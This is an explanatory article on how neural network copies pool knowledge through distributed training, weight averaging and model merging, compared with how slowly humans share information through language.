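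With a billion weights and two copies, this streaming method reached the same loss as gradient averaging, 2.45, after 250 billion tokens. It moved 11 terabytes between the two sites, about 400 times less than the 4,418 that gradient averaging would have moved. Douillard and colleagues calculated that training over a link of one gigabit per second would take just under nine hours, instead of 46 days with gradient averaging. In a shorter test, on 25 billion tokens from another text collection, streaming reached a loss of 2.50 with two copies and 2.53 with four, slightly worse than the 2.49 from gradient averaging.

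They also measured how closely the copies' changes agreed in direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite. Agreement began at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of the training and ended at about −0.1. It was lower for larger models. The total changes that two copies make between exchanges therefore point in almost unrelated directions, even though both copies are learning the same language.

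Averaging still lowered the loss, in one test from 2.77 for a single copy to 2.68 for the model made by averaging all the copies' weights. But the two scored the same on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

Averaging changes that point in unrelated directions gives a shorter change. For example, eight equally long changes at right angles to one another average to one about a third as long. This may explain another finding by Charles and colleagues, that the best learning rate for the outer optimiser rises with the number of copies.

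### Copies that do not wait for each other

In all these versions, a copy that breaks down or falls behind makes the others wait. Google's first large system, in 2012, avoided this by letting each copy send in its gradients whenever it was ready. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, applies the same idea to changes in weights instead of gradients.

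A central program holds the common weights. Each copy trains on its own data without pausing and regularly reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a part of the model is due for an exchange, the central program waits for a minimum number of copies to report, then collects that part from them and from any others that report within a short grace period. It averages the results, counting copies more heavily if they have processed more tokens in fewer steps, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the new values. Each copy then overwrites its own values for that part. The copies may never all be identical, which is another departure from Hinton's description.

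The team simulated hardware failures, assuming that each chip breaks down once a year. In a cluster of 2.4 million chips, one would then fail about every 13 seconds. A single synchronous run that can drop faulty machines would spend only 40% of the cluster's time on useful work, compared with 80% for eight independent copies and 86% for 16. The team reports that the models it trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of text and images. *HeLoCo* (2026) extends asynchronous training to copies with unequal data and hardware.

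### Runs across distant sites

Most of the experiments above measured real learning but only calculated the effect of slow links. But in 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Decoupled DiLoCo has since trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the run needed 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training. On standard language benchmarks, the model matched one trained in a single datacentre.

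Many current models are far larger. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, keeping the chips almost fully busy while training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, takes 4 gigabits per second of bandwidth with streaming and 1,000 with gradient averaging. These experiments did not test whether quality would hold at that size, because their largest model was about a fiftieth as large.

The research group Epoch AI has looked at how far training over several sites could go, mainly because enough electricity is hard to find in one place. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. At the time, xAI's Colossus datacentre in Memphis had 350 megawatts. Epoch AI expects developers to build single datacentres of several gigawatts before they turn to this option.

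Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes such plans from the more popular idea of many independent owners pooling their machines over the internet. Large companies are already connecting their own gigawatt-scale datacentres, and they can pay for much faster links than volunteers can. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously across more than one datacentre, so a company with such links does not have to let its copies drift apart.

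## Can copies that studied different subjects be merged into one?

In the training methods described so far, the copies repeatedly return to the same weights while they learn, as do Hinton's thousand students. But the online lecture notes *Hinton* give a larger version of the example, in which 10,000 copies each take a different course and then average, after which all 10,000 know every course. Taken literally, this version merges the copies into one network in a single step, after they have finished specializing.

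Merging a few specialist copies into one model works fairly well if they all started from the same large, capable model. With more specialists or longer separate training, more of what they learned is lost. Researchers have often tested merging because it would take little compute to build a versatile model this way.

### Merging copies that studied the same subject

The easiest case is a group of copies that all learned the same thing. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) took a network already trained on a large general collection of images and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further on a narrower dataset, 72 times from the same starting weights. Every run used ImageNet, but settings such as the learning rate varied.

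The average of all 72 networks classified 79.97% of the test images correctly, slightly fewer than the best single network's 80.38%. Wortsman and colleagues then ranked the networks by accuracy on a separate set of images and added them to the average in that order, keeping each one only if it did not lower that accuracy. This "greedy soup" reached 81.03% on the test images. Running all 72 networks and averaging their outputs gave 81.19%, but takes 72 times as much computing per image as running one. The plain average did better than the best single network on five collections of unusual pictures, such as sketches, scoring 51.45% against 47.83%.

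Networks trained separately can therefore be averaged, at least when they start from the same weights. But these networks had all learned from the same photographs, so the average only had to preserve what they shared, and copies that studied different subjects share much less.

### What a plain average does to specialists

If k specialists start from the same weights, their plain average contains 1/k of each specialist's change. The alternative is to add the full changes to the starting weights. Which works better depends on whether the specialists changed the same weights.

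| Changes made by the specialists | Plain average | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Four specialists, each +8 on a different weight | +2 on each weight | +8 on each weight |
| Two specialists, both +8 on the same weight | +8 | +16 |
| Two specialists, +8 and −6 on the same weight | +1 | +2 |

In the first row, averaging leaves each subject with a quarter of the change it needs, while adding preserves all four subjects. With 10,000 specialists, averaging would leave a change of 0.0008 where 8 is needed. In the second row, adding overshoots and averaging gives the right weight. In the third row, the two subjects interfere, and neither method gives a weight that suits either subject.

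Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call a specialist's change its *task vector*. It is the list of numbers left after subtracting the starting weights from the specialist's weights. They merge with a formula that covers both options:

merged w = starting w + λ × (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₖ)

Setting λ to 1/k gives the plain average and setting it to 1 gives the sum. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on held-out examples.

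They first checked that these changes contain what the specialists learned. They fine-tuned an image network on eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images. When they subtracted a task's change from the starting weights instead of adding it, average accuracy on the targeted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, which served as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

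Adding the weight changes of two specialists gave a network with 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, on average over all pairs. The best merge of all eight reached 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy. The changes for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which Ilharco and colleagues suggest is why they interfere so little. The changes for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, pointed in more similar directions.

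### Resolving conflicts between changes

In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found two reasons why merged networks lose accuracy. First, most of a specialist's changes hardly matter, since keeping only the largest fifth gave about the same performance, but in a merge they dilute the important changes of other specialists. Second, specialists often move the same weight in opposite directions. This happened even between two specialists and became more common with every specialist added.

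The TIES method deals with both problems. Suppose five specialists changed one weight by +0.8, +0.5, −0.4, +0.01 and −0.02. The plain average is about 0.18. TIES first sets each specialist's small changes to zero, which here removes the last two. The remaining changes add up to +0.9, so the merged change will be positive. TIES then averages only the positive changes, 0.8 and 0.5, which gives 0.65. This is roughly the change that the two specialists that raised the weight needed, but it discards the change from the one that lowered it.

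Yadav and colleagues tested this on the same eight image tasks with a smaller and a larger network. The table shows average accuracy. The first row comes from Ilharco and colleagues' tests of the same two networks.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Before any specialisation | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| Plain average of eight specialists | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| Task arithmetic, with λ tuned | 70.1% | 84.5% |
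| TIES | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| One network trained on all eight tasks | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Eight separate specialists | 90.5% | 94.2% |

Percentages of specialist accuracy, such as the 91.2% above, make merging look better than it is, because the network could already do part of each task before it specialised. The plain average preserved 41% of the specialists' improvement in the smaller network and 50% in the larger one, while TIES preserved 60% and 72%. A single network of the same size did almost as well as the eight specialists when it trained on all the tasks together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the loss.

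Another of their experiments points to the likely cause. On eleven language tasks, the specialists averaged 71.4%, a jointly trained network 73.1% and a TIES merge 66.4%. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the signs TIES had chosen with those of the jointly trained network's changes, the merge's score rose to 72.0%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from moving weights in the wrong direction for the tasks as a whole, and no specialist's own data contain the information needed to choose the right one.

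### Longer separate training

Newer methods have closed much of the gap between merged models and specialists on the eight image tasks. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), the best merge of the smaller network reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for fully trained specialists. The method, Iso-C, adds up the changes in each layer, splits the sum into independent directions and makes them equally strong, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the rest.

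Horoi and colleagues mainly studied how long specialists should train before merging. They trained image and language specialists for 2 to 2,048 steps and merged them at each stage. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the image specialists improved from 88.4% to 90.0%, but merges made with task arithmetic, TIES and a similar method became about 3 points worse. The language specialists improved from 78.2% to 81.9%, while most merging methods lost between 2.4 and 4.6 points. Only plain averaging did not get worse with longer training, but it did worse than the other methods overall.

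Horoi and colleagues attribute this to hard examples. A network learns the easy, typical examples early in training, and later mostly memorises a small number of unusual, hard ones. Merging kept the easy examples but lost most of the hard ones. They found the same pattern in language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights, and a stronger one in specialists that had trained only a small set of added weights. Stopping each specialist's training early, at a point suited to its task, improved the merges.

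Earlier results fit this explanation. Ilharco and colleagues had found that weight changes taken after a few hundred training steps already pointed almost in their final direction and merged about as well as those from the full training run. This is a problem for Hinton's students, who spend a whole degree apart and so have plenty of time to learn the kind of detail that merging loses.

### More specialists

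In the 2023 tests by Yadav and colleagues, merging two language specialists with TIES or task arithmetic caused almost no loss in performance, but every method got worse as the number of specialists grew. Those networks had fewer than a billion weights. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged two to eight specialists based on versions of Google's PaLM-2 language model with 1 to 64 billion weights.

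Merging worked much better when the specialists started from a better model. With 8 billion weights, merges of two specialists reached 0.66 of the specialists' performance, and merges of eight reached 0.39. When the specialists started from a version of PaLM-2 that had already learned to follow a wide range of instructions, the figures were 0.91 and 0.86, though part of that difference may be ability that the starting model already had. Larger models also merged better, and at 64 billion weights the choice of merging method hardly mattered. On tasks that none of the specialists had trained on, merges of more than six large specialists beat a network trained on all the specialists' tasks together.

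Companies also use merging in products. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model with 111 billion weights, describes combining several specialists by weighted averaging. The merged model scored only 1.8% lower on average than the best specialist, and the great majority of scores stayed within 2.5%. Programming ability declined most.

These merges combined few specialists, and other experiments suggest that the benefit of adding more levels off quickly. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, merged two to ten specialists, each a set of added weights trained on a different dataset. With one method, the score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 11.8 with two specialists to 15.8 with four, and was 15.4 with ten. The slight decline is within the variation between runs, but scores levelled off on most of their tests. They argue that specialists add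 less to one another when their weight changes are similar. Consistent with this, merging two specialists from different sciences worked better on their physics tests than merging two from the same science.

The largest study is Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, which covers 10,866 merged models. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and trained nine specialists at each size. Five covered branches of mathematics, and the others covered programming, physics, chemistry and biology. They then merged different combinations and found that the average loss follows a simple formula:

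loss = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, and A and b are constants for a given model size. The first few specialists bring most of the improvement, and merging six gave about 90% of the benefit of merging all nine. Larger models had a lower minimum loss. With all nine specialists merged, the loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that merging worked nearly as well as training one model on all nine subjects, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

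The curve begins with a single specialist picked at random, which is poor at most of the other subjects. This gives Hinton's picture only limited support, because it shows that a merge beats a random specialist but doesn't show whether it matches the right specialist in each subject.

The floor is the more serious problem. Wang, Gu and colleagues derive it as approximately the loss after moving the starting weights by the average change of all possible specialists. Adding specialists brings the merged network closer to that average, just as a larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient. Merging keeps changes that many subjects share, but a change that helps only one subject shrinks as more specialists are added. According to the formula, with b close to zero, going from nine specialists to 10,000 would remove only about the last ninth of the loss that merging can remove. Their largest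 pool had 16 subjects, so this is a long extrapolation, but it gives no reason to expect that 10,000 merged specialists would master 10,000 courses.

### Specialists that keep their own weights

Keeping the copies separate avoids interference. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) describes training separate language models on different kinds of text, such as scientific or legal writing. Users can then combine the specialists' predictions or average their weights into a single model. The largest version had 64 specialists with 350 million weights each, or 22.4 billion in all. It performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 2.5 times as much computing. Combining the predictions worked less well when each specialist trained on a random share of the text, so the advantage came from specialisation.

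Another option is *routing*, which sends each question to the specialist for its subject. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the specialists into a single mixture-of-experts model. The specialists start from one common model and train independently, so a hardware failure in one run does not stop the others.

Routing keeps each subject's weights separate, so no subject's weight changes shrink by a factor of k. But the total number of weights grows with the number of subjects. 10,000 courses would require 10,000 specialists, and no single model would have learned every course. A question that draws on two courses may also go to a specialist trained on only one of them.

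### Averaging before the courses end

Repeated averaging recovers much of what a single average loses. With the four specialists that each need +8 on a different weight, every weight stands at 2 after the first average. Each copy then raises its own weight back to 8, while the other three copies still have that weight at 2, so the second average is 3.5. The third is 4.6. After ten rounds the weights reach 7.5, and after 20 they are almost exactly 8.

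When copies study different subjects, the number of exchanges needed grows with the number of copies. With 10,000 copies and no overlap between their courses, the network gains only one ten-thousandth of what it has left to learn from each course per exchange. After 128 exchanges, the number in the main DiLoCo experiment, it would have learned about 1% of each course, and it would need about 23,000 exchanges to reach 90%. These figures are pessimistic, because real courses overlap and DiLoCo's outer optimiser amplifies changes that keep pointing in the same direction.

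Copies that average their gradients after every step match a single network that studies all the courses at once, so it doesn't matter which copy takes which course. For these copies, Hinton's claim holds to the extent that a single network can learn all the material. The joint training results above suggest that one network can learn at least eight tasks.

There is good evidence that small numbers of copies can be merged when they exchange updates less often. DiLoCo lost little performance when its eight copies trained on different kinds of text, but uneven data made federated averaging much slower on the handwritten digits. Neither experiment came close to training thousands of copies on a separate subject each.

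## Why must the copies start from the same weights?

Every method described so far starts the copies from the same weights. Otherwise, averaging usually destroys what the networks have learned, because the same weight has a different function in each network. Even large networks that start from the same weights can fail to average well if they train separately from the very beginning of training. Researchers can now align some networks that started from different weights, but language models merged this way are still clearly worse than the originals.

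Developers can easily meet this requirement, because a computer can copy weights exactly. But it limits averaging to copies of one model. Models from two different companies can't pool their knowledge this way, and neither can two brains, because they never shared the same connection strengths.

### The order of the units

*Hidden units* are the neurons between a network's input and its output. Their order within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output, because the next layer still receives the same numbers through the same connection strengths. This property is called *permutation symmetry*.

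A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings (1,000 × 999 × … × 1), a number with 2,568 digits. Each ordering gives a different list of weights, yet they all compute the same function. The total for a whole network is the product of the counts for its layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for the image network ResNet-50 at a 1 followed by 55,109 zeros.

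A network with one input x, two hidden units and one output is enough to show why the starting weights matter for averaging. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's result by that unit's output weight and adds the two products to get the output.

| | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
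|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Its twin | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks return their input x unchanged. In network A, unit 1 handles positive inputs and unit 2 handles negative ones, and in its twin the roles are swapped. Averaging their weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Averaging their outputs instead would give x.

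The random starting weights decide which arrangement a network ends up with. When a network learns to output x, training leads to network A if its input weights and its output weights both start at 0.5 and −0.5, and to the twin if both start at −0.5 and 0.5. Copies that start from the same weights all reach the same arrangement, so their average works. Developers can't avoid the problem by giving every unit the same starting weights, because the units would then receive identical gradients and never learn to do different jobs.

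### Loss barriers

To find out how well two networks average, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. They mix a share 1 − α of network A's weights with a share α of network B's, and vary α from 0 to 1. The plain average is the point where α = 0.5. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two networks' own losses:

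barrier = highest value, over all α, of L((1 − α)A + αB) − [(1 − α)L(A) + αL(B)]

For network A and its twin, the mixture outputs (1 − 2α)² × x. If x = 2 and the loss is ½(output − 2)², both networks have a loss of 0. A quarter of the way along the line between them, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 1.125. Halfway, the output is 0 and the loss is 2, so the barrier is 2. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call this *linear mode connectivity*, where a "mode" is a solution that training has reached.

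Before they proposed federated averaging, McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had two hidden layers of 200 units and took 240 training steps on its own 600 images. When the networks started from different random weights, averaging their trained weights produced a network much worse than either. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a significantly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone, so it had gained from both sets of images.

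### Large networks that part too early

A shared start was enough for small networks on an easy task, but not for the larger ones that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of a network with random weights and trained both on the same images, randomly ordering and altering the images differently for each copy. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the error rose by less than a percentage point along the straight line between the two copies' weights. For four larger networks, it rose to the level of random guessing.

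They then trained a single network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies separately. The table shows how much of the training the copies had to share for the error along the line to rise by less than two percentage points.

| Network | Images | Share of training in common |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
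| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

In the two CIFAR-10 networks, copies that split later average better even when they have just as much time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues let the copies train for the full number of steps after the split, and the results were practically the same.

So it matters when the copies separate as well as how long they stay apart. After the common phase, two copies of ResNet-50 could complete the remaining 80% of training separately and still be averaged safely, far more than the "tiny bit of learning" Hinton allows. This may be why Google's 2012 system worked better when one copy trained alone at first, and why specialists merge well when they start from a capable model. But Frankle's copies all learned from the same images, so the experiment shows that averaging them does no harm but could not show whether averaging combines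 different knowledge.

### Putting the units back in order

If two independently trained networks differ only in the order of their units, reordering one of them should make averaging possible. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that this is true of most solutions that ordinary training finds, provided the networks are wide enough, with enough units in each layer. They proved it only for networks with a single wide hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

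Nobody can try all the orderings of a realistic network, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. They compared networks trained from different random weights with randomly reordered versions of a single trained network, for which the conjecture is true by construction. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers in the two groups were very similar. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this is weak evidence, because the barriers would look just as similar if independent training led to several kinds of solution that no reordering can connect.

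Git Re-Basin searches directly for a good ordering of the units. The fastest version uses only the weights. It scores every pairing of a unit in network A with a unit in the same layer of network B by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score. Reordering one layer changes the scores in its neighbours, so the program goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairings stop changing. This took 33 seconds for ResNet-50. In the two-unit example, it would pair network A's unit 1 with the twin's unit 2, which makes the twin identical to network A, so averaging the two would change nothing. A slower version pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs, and the slowest uses training to find the ordering.

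The results depended strongly on width. Reordering removed the barrier on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 of standard width kept a barrier, which shrank to zero as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the network. On ImageNet, reordering removed 67% of ResNet-50's barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that a network needs enough width for the complexity of its data, so a wider ResNet-50 might do better. In the shallow networks that Entezari and colleagues studied, though, the barrier before reordering grew with width until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, then shrank.

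Ainsworth and colleagues also built a counterexample by hand, a pair of tiny networks that can't be averaged successfully however the units within their layers are reordered. Both networks classify points perfectly by checking whether a point lies to the left of one line and above another. One network checks the horizontal position in its first layer and the vertical position in its second, and the other does the reverse. They conclude that the success of reordering depends on the kind of solution that ordinary training tends to find. Their method also fails on networks early in training.

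### Restoring the signal

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found a second reason why averages of deep networks fail. Even well-matched units in two networks don't respond identically. The correlation between their activities is typically about 0.4, and averaging two signals that only partly agree gives a weaker signal. If the two units vary equally strongly, then:

variance of the averaged unit = (0.5 + 0.5 × correlation) × variance of one unit

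If two units have a correlation of 0.4, their average keeps 70% of the variance. The next layer weakens the signal further. By the last layers of the deep image networks measured, the variance had fallen by more than a factor of ten. In a 35-layer network it was almost zero, so the output hardly depended on the input.

One remedy is to run about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network and rescale each unit so that the mean and spread of its output match those in the original networks. The table shows how accurate the average of two reordered networks is.

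| Network and images | Average without rescaling | Average with rescaling | Original networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% | about 77% |
| ResNet-50 of double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% | about 77% |

Doubling the width cut the remaining loss of accuracy on ImageNet from about 20 points to 13. Rescaling also explained why earlier results disagreed. Ainsworth and colleagues had removed the barrier between wide ResNets, while another group with a strong matching method had failed on ordinary ones. Jordan and colleagues noticed that the successful networks used layer normalisation, which rescales activity every time the network runs and so corrects part of the weakening.

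These results are all for pairs of networks, whereas Hinton's argument involves thousands of copies. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that it is easier to find a good ordering for each pair than to find one ordering per network that works with all the others, and conjectures that the first can exist when the second does not. Entezari and colleagues had already found that their search did much better with two networks than with five. Git Re-Basin has a version for larger groups, which repeatedly aligns one network with the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises this version because the average of unaligned networks may be a bad network. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until one network remains.

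### Aligning transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which have other symmetries besides reordering. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. We can rotate the whole list, like turning the axes of a map, if every layer's weights undo the rotation when they read and apply it when they write. The attention heads, which fetch information from other tokens, allow similar changes, such as doubling one set of weights and halving the set that follows. Two transformers can therefore compute the same function with their units in the same order and still have very different weights.

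Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, looked for both the ordering and the rotation. They began with a method like Git Re-Basin's, then refined the result by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged network. The table shows the loss barrier between two small six-layer transformers that started from different weights.

| Transformer | Plain average | Reordering only | Reordering and rotation |
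|---|---|---|---|
| Images, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Images, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Language, GPT-2 design | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

With a barrier of 4.35, the averaged language model typically gives the correct next token about 1/77 of the probability that the original models give it. With a barrier of 0.41, it gives the token about two-thirds of that probability.

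Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to much larger models. They changed both models to bring them into alignment, where earlier methods had changed only one. They prove that this adds no new possibilities in principle, but it made good alignments easier to find. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text at the midpoint between two models. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,000.

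| Pair of models | Original models | Plain average | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 65 and 71 | 36,100 | 73 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 18 and 18 | 1,760 | 22 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 13 and 13 | 558 | 16 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 15 and 16 | 27,900 | 27 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 11 and 12 | 30,600 | 52 |

Every pair was nearly useless until it was aligned, which took about a day on four GPUs for the largest models. The OLMo result shows that size alone does not guarantee success. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training also matter.

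The perplexities probably overstate how well the method works, because Li and Shen used Wikipedia text both to find the alignment and to test it. A mixture with 10% of one 6.9-billion-weight model scored 9.7, better than either original, which suggests that the alignment had partly adapted the mixture to this kind of text. The merged models did much worse on other tasks. The original Pythia model with 1 billion weights answered 84% of science questions correctly, the plain average 36% and the aligned average 64%. On a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers, the scores were 71%, 54% and 56%, so the aligned model was only slightly better than guessing.

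### Averaging without harm and pooling knowledge

A barrier of zero means that the average is no worse than the networks that went into it. For pooling, the average also has to be better than each network on everything they learned combined, and ideally as good as one network trained on all the data. Most experiments with independently initialized networks can't show this, because both networks learned from the same data. In each of Li and Shen's Pythia pairs, for example, one network trained on a text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed.

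Ainsworth and colleagues tested pooling by dividing the CIFAR-100 images between two ResNet-20 networks, so that each received 80% of the images for one half of the classes and 20% for the other half. After reordering, the merged network had a lower loss on the full test set than either original. However, it was not more accurate than both of them, and it did worse than a network trained on all the images and worse than running both networks and combining their outputs. When Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with standard ResNets and rescaling, the loss of the best mixture fell from 1.73 to 1.30. They attribute part of the gain to the better type of network.

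This is pooling, but a mild kind, since both networks had learned something about every class. The nearest equivalent for language models is the Hugging Face pair, because one model trained on educational web pages and the other on a mixed collection called the Pile. After alignment, their average was clearly worse than either model on Wikipedia text, and Li and Shen did not test how much it kept of what each model had learned from its own collection.

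## How much can one person pass to another through language?

Two brains never start with the same connection strengths, so people have to pool what they know by talking, writing and showing. Language is very slow when measured in bits. A sentence carries roughly a hundred bits, and a lifetime of non-stop listening would bring in about ten gigabytes. These figures are fairly reliable as orders of magnitude, but they don't measure much of what makes language useful.

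### Surprisal and entropy rate

The *surprisal* of a word is the number of bits it carries for a particular receiver. It depends on the probability p that the receiver gave to that word:

surprisal = −log₂ p

The surprisals of successive words add up because their probabilities multiply. The *entropy rate* of a language is the average surprisal per letter, word or second for an ideal receiver, who predicts as well as possible from everything that came before. Real receivers predict less well, so their average surprisal is higher.

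In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy rate of English by having people guess a text one letter at a time. In one passage, a reader guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. In another version, the reader kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. Those numbers contain the same information as the text, because an identical twin who guessed in the same way could use them to reconstruct it. The twin would have to be "mathematically, not just biologically identical", a condition that copies of a neural network meet but people do not.

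Most of the numbers in the list of guess counts are 1, so the list takes few bits to write down. When readers knew the preceding 100 letters, they guessed the next one on the first try 80 times out of 100. From how often each number of guesses occurred, Shannon calculated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting spaces. If all 27 characters were equally likely, it would have 4.8.

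English words average 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, so Shannon's limits correspond to between 3.3 and 7.2 bits per word. Hinton's figure of six bits is within that range. At six bits per word, a 17-word sentence carries 102 bits, enough to single out one of 2¹⁰² possibilities, or about five million trillion trillion. With Shannon's limits, the same sentence carries between 56 and 122 bits.

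The samples were small and came from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson. Shannon also noted that readers were generally somewhat worse at predicting newspapers, scientific writing and poetry, so a sentence from a textbook may carry more bits than one from a novel.

### The speed of speech

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading the same 15 short texts aloud in translation. They cut out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds and measured how many syllables each person spoke per second. They also used large collections of written text to calculate the average surprisal of a syllable given the previous one in the same word. Multiplying the two figures gives the information rate in bits per second.

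A syllable carried from 4.8 bits of information in Basque to 8.0 bits in Vietnamese, but people spoke more slowly in languages with more information per syllable. Speech conveyed an average of 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5, and the languages differed less in this rate than in the number of syllables spoken per second.

This is probably more than a listener takes in, because listeners also use the earlier words, the grammar and the topic to predict what comes next, and ordinary speech has pauses. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates only 13 bits per second for listening to English, assuming 160 words a minute (the recommended speed for presentations), five characters per word and one bit per character.

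### Ten bits a second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister collected such estimates for many human activities and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits per second. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. A typist's choice of key counts toward the rate, but how hard they press it does not.

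| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (the figure from Coupé and colleagues) | 39 |

A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder inspected one for 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5, or about 12 bits per second. The figure of 10 bits per second is clearly rounded. Estimates for activities that involve language range from 10 to 45 bits per second, partly because researchers make different assumptions about how well people predict what comes next.

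Zheng and Meister argue that the brain sets this limit, because competitors who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded spend about as long inspecting it as moving their hands. They predict that an implant connecting Elon Musk's brain to a computer would carry about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. If they are right, a direct link between two brains would not let people share knowledge the way copies of an AI model do. But they base this prediction on people who used their ordinary senses and muscles.

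Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, also neuroscientists, dispute the general figure. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), they object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which engages most neurons and carries most of a person's information. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

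The objection does not affect the figures for language, and if anything it supports Hinton's contrast. A tennis player's brain may control a serve at thousands of bits per second, but the player can describe the serve to a pupil only at the speed of speech.

### A lifetime of listening

Someone who listened at 39 bits per second for two billion seconds (about 63 years), without sleep or silence, would receive 78 billion bits, or roughly ten gigabytes. Zheng and Meister do a similar calculation with 10 bits per second for 100 years and get a little under four gigabytes.

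Real people receive far less. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20. At six bits a word, that is 23 to 300 megabytes.

Listening would also be slow for Hinton's thousand students. A course with 30 hours of lectures at 160 words a minute contains 288,000 words, or about 1.7 million bits. One student would need 30,000 hours to hear all thousand courses, which is about ten years at eight hours a day, not counting practice or revision.

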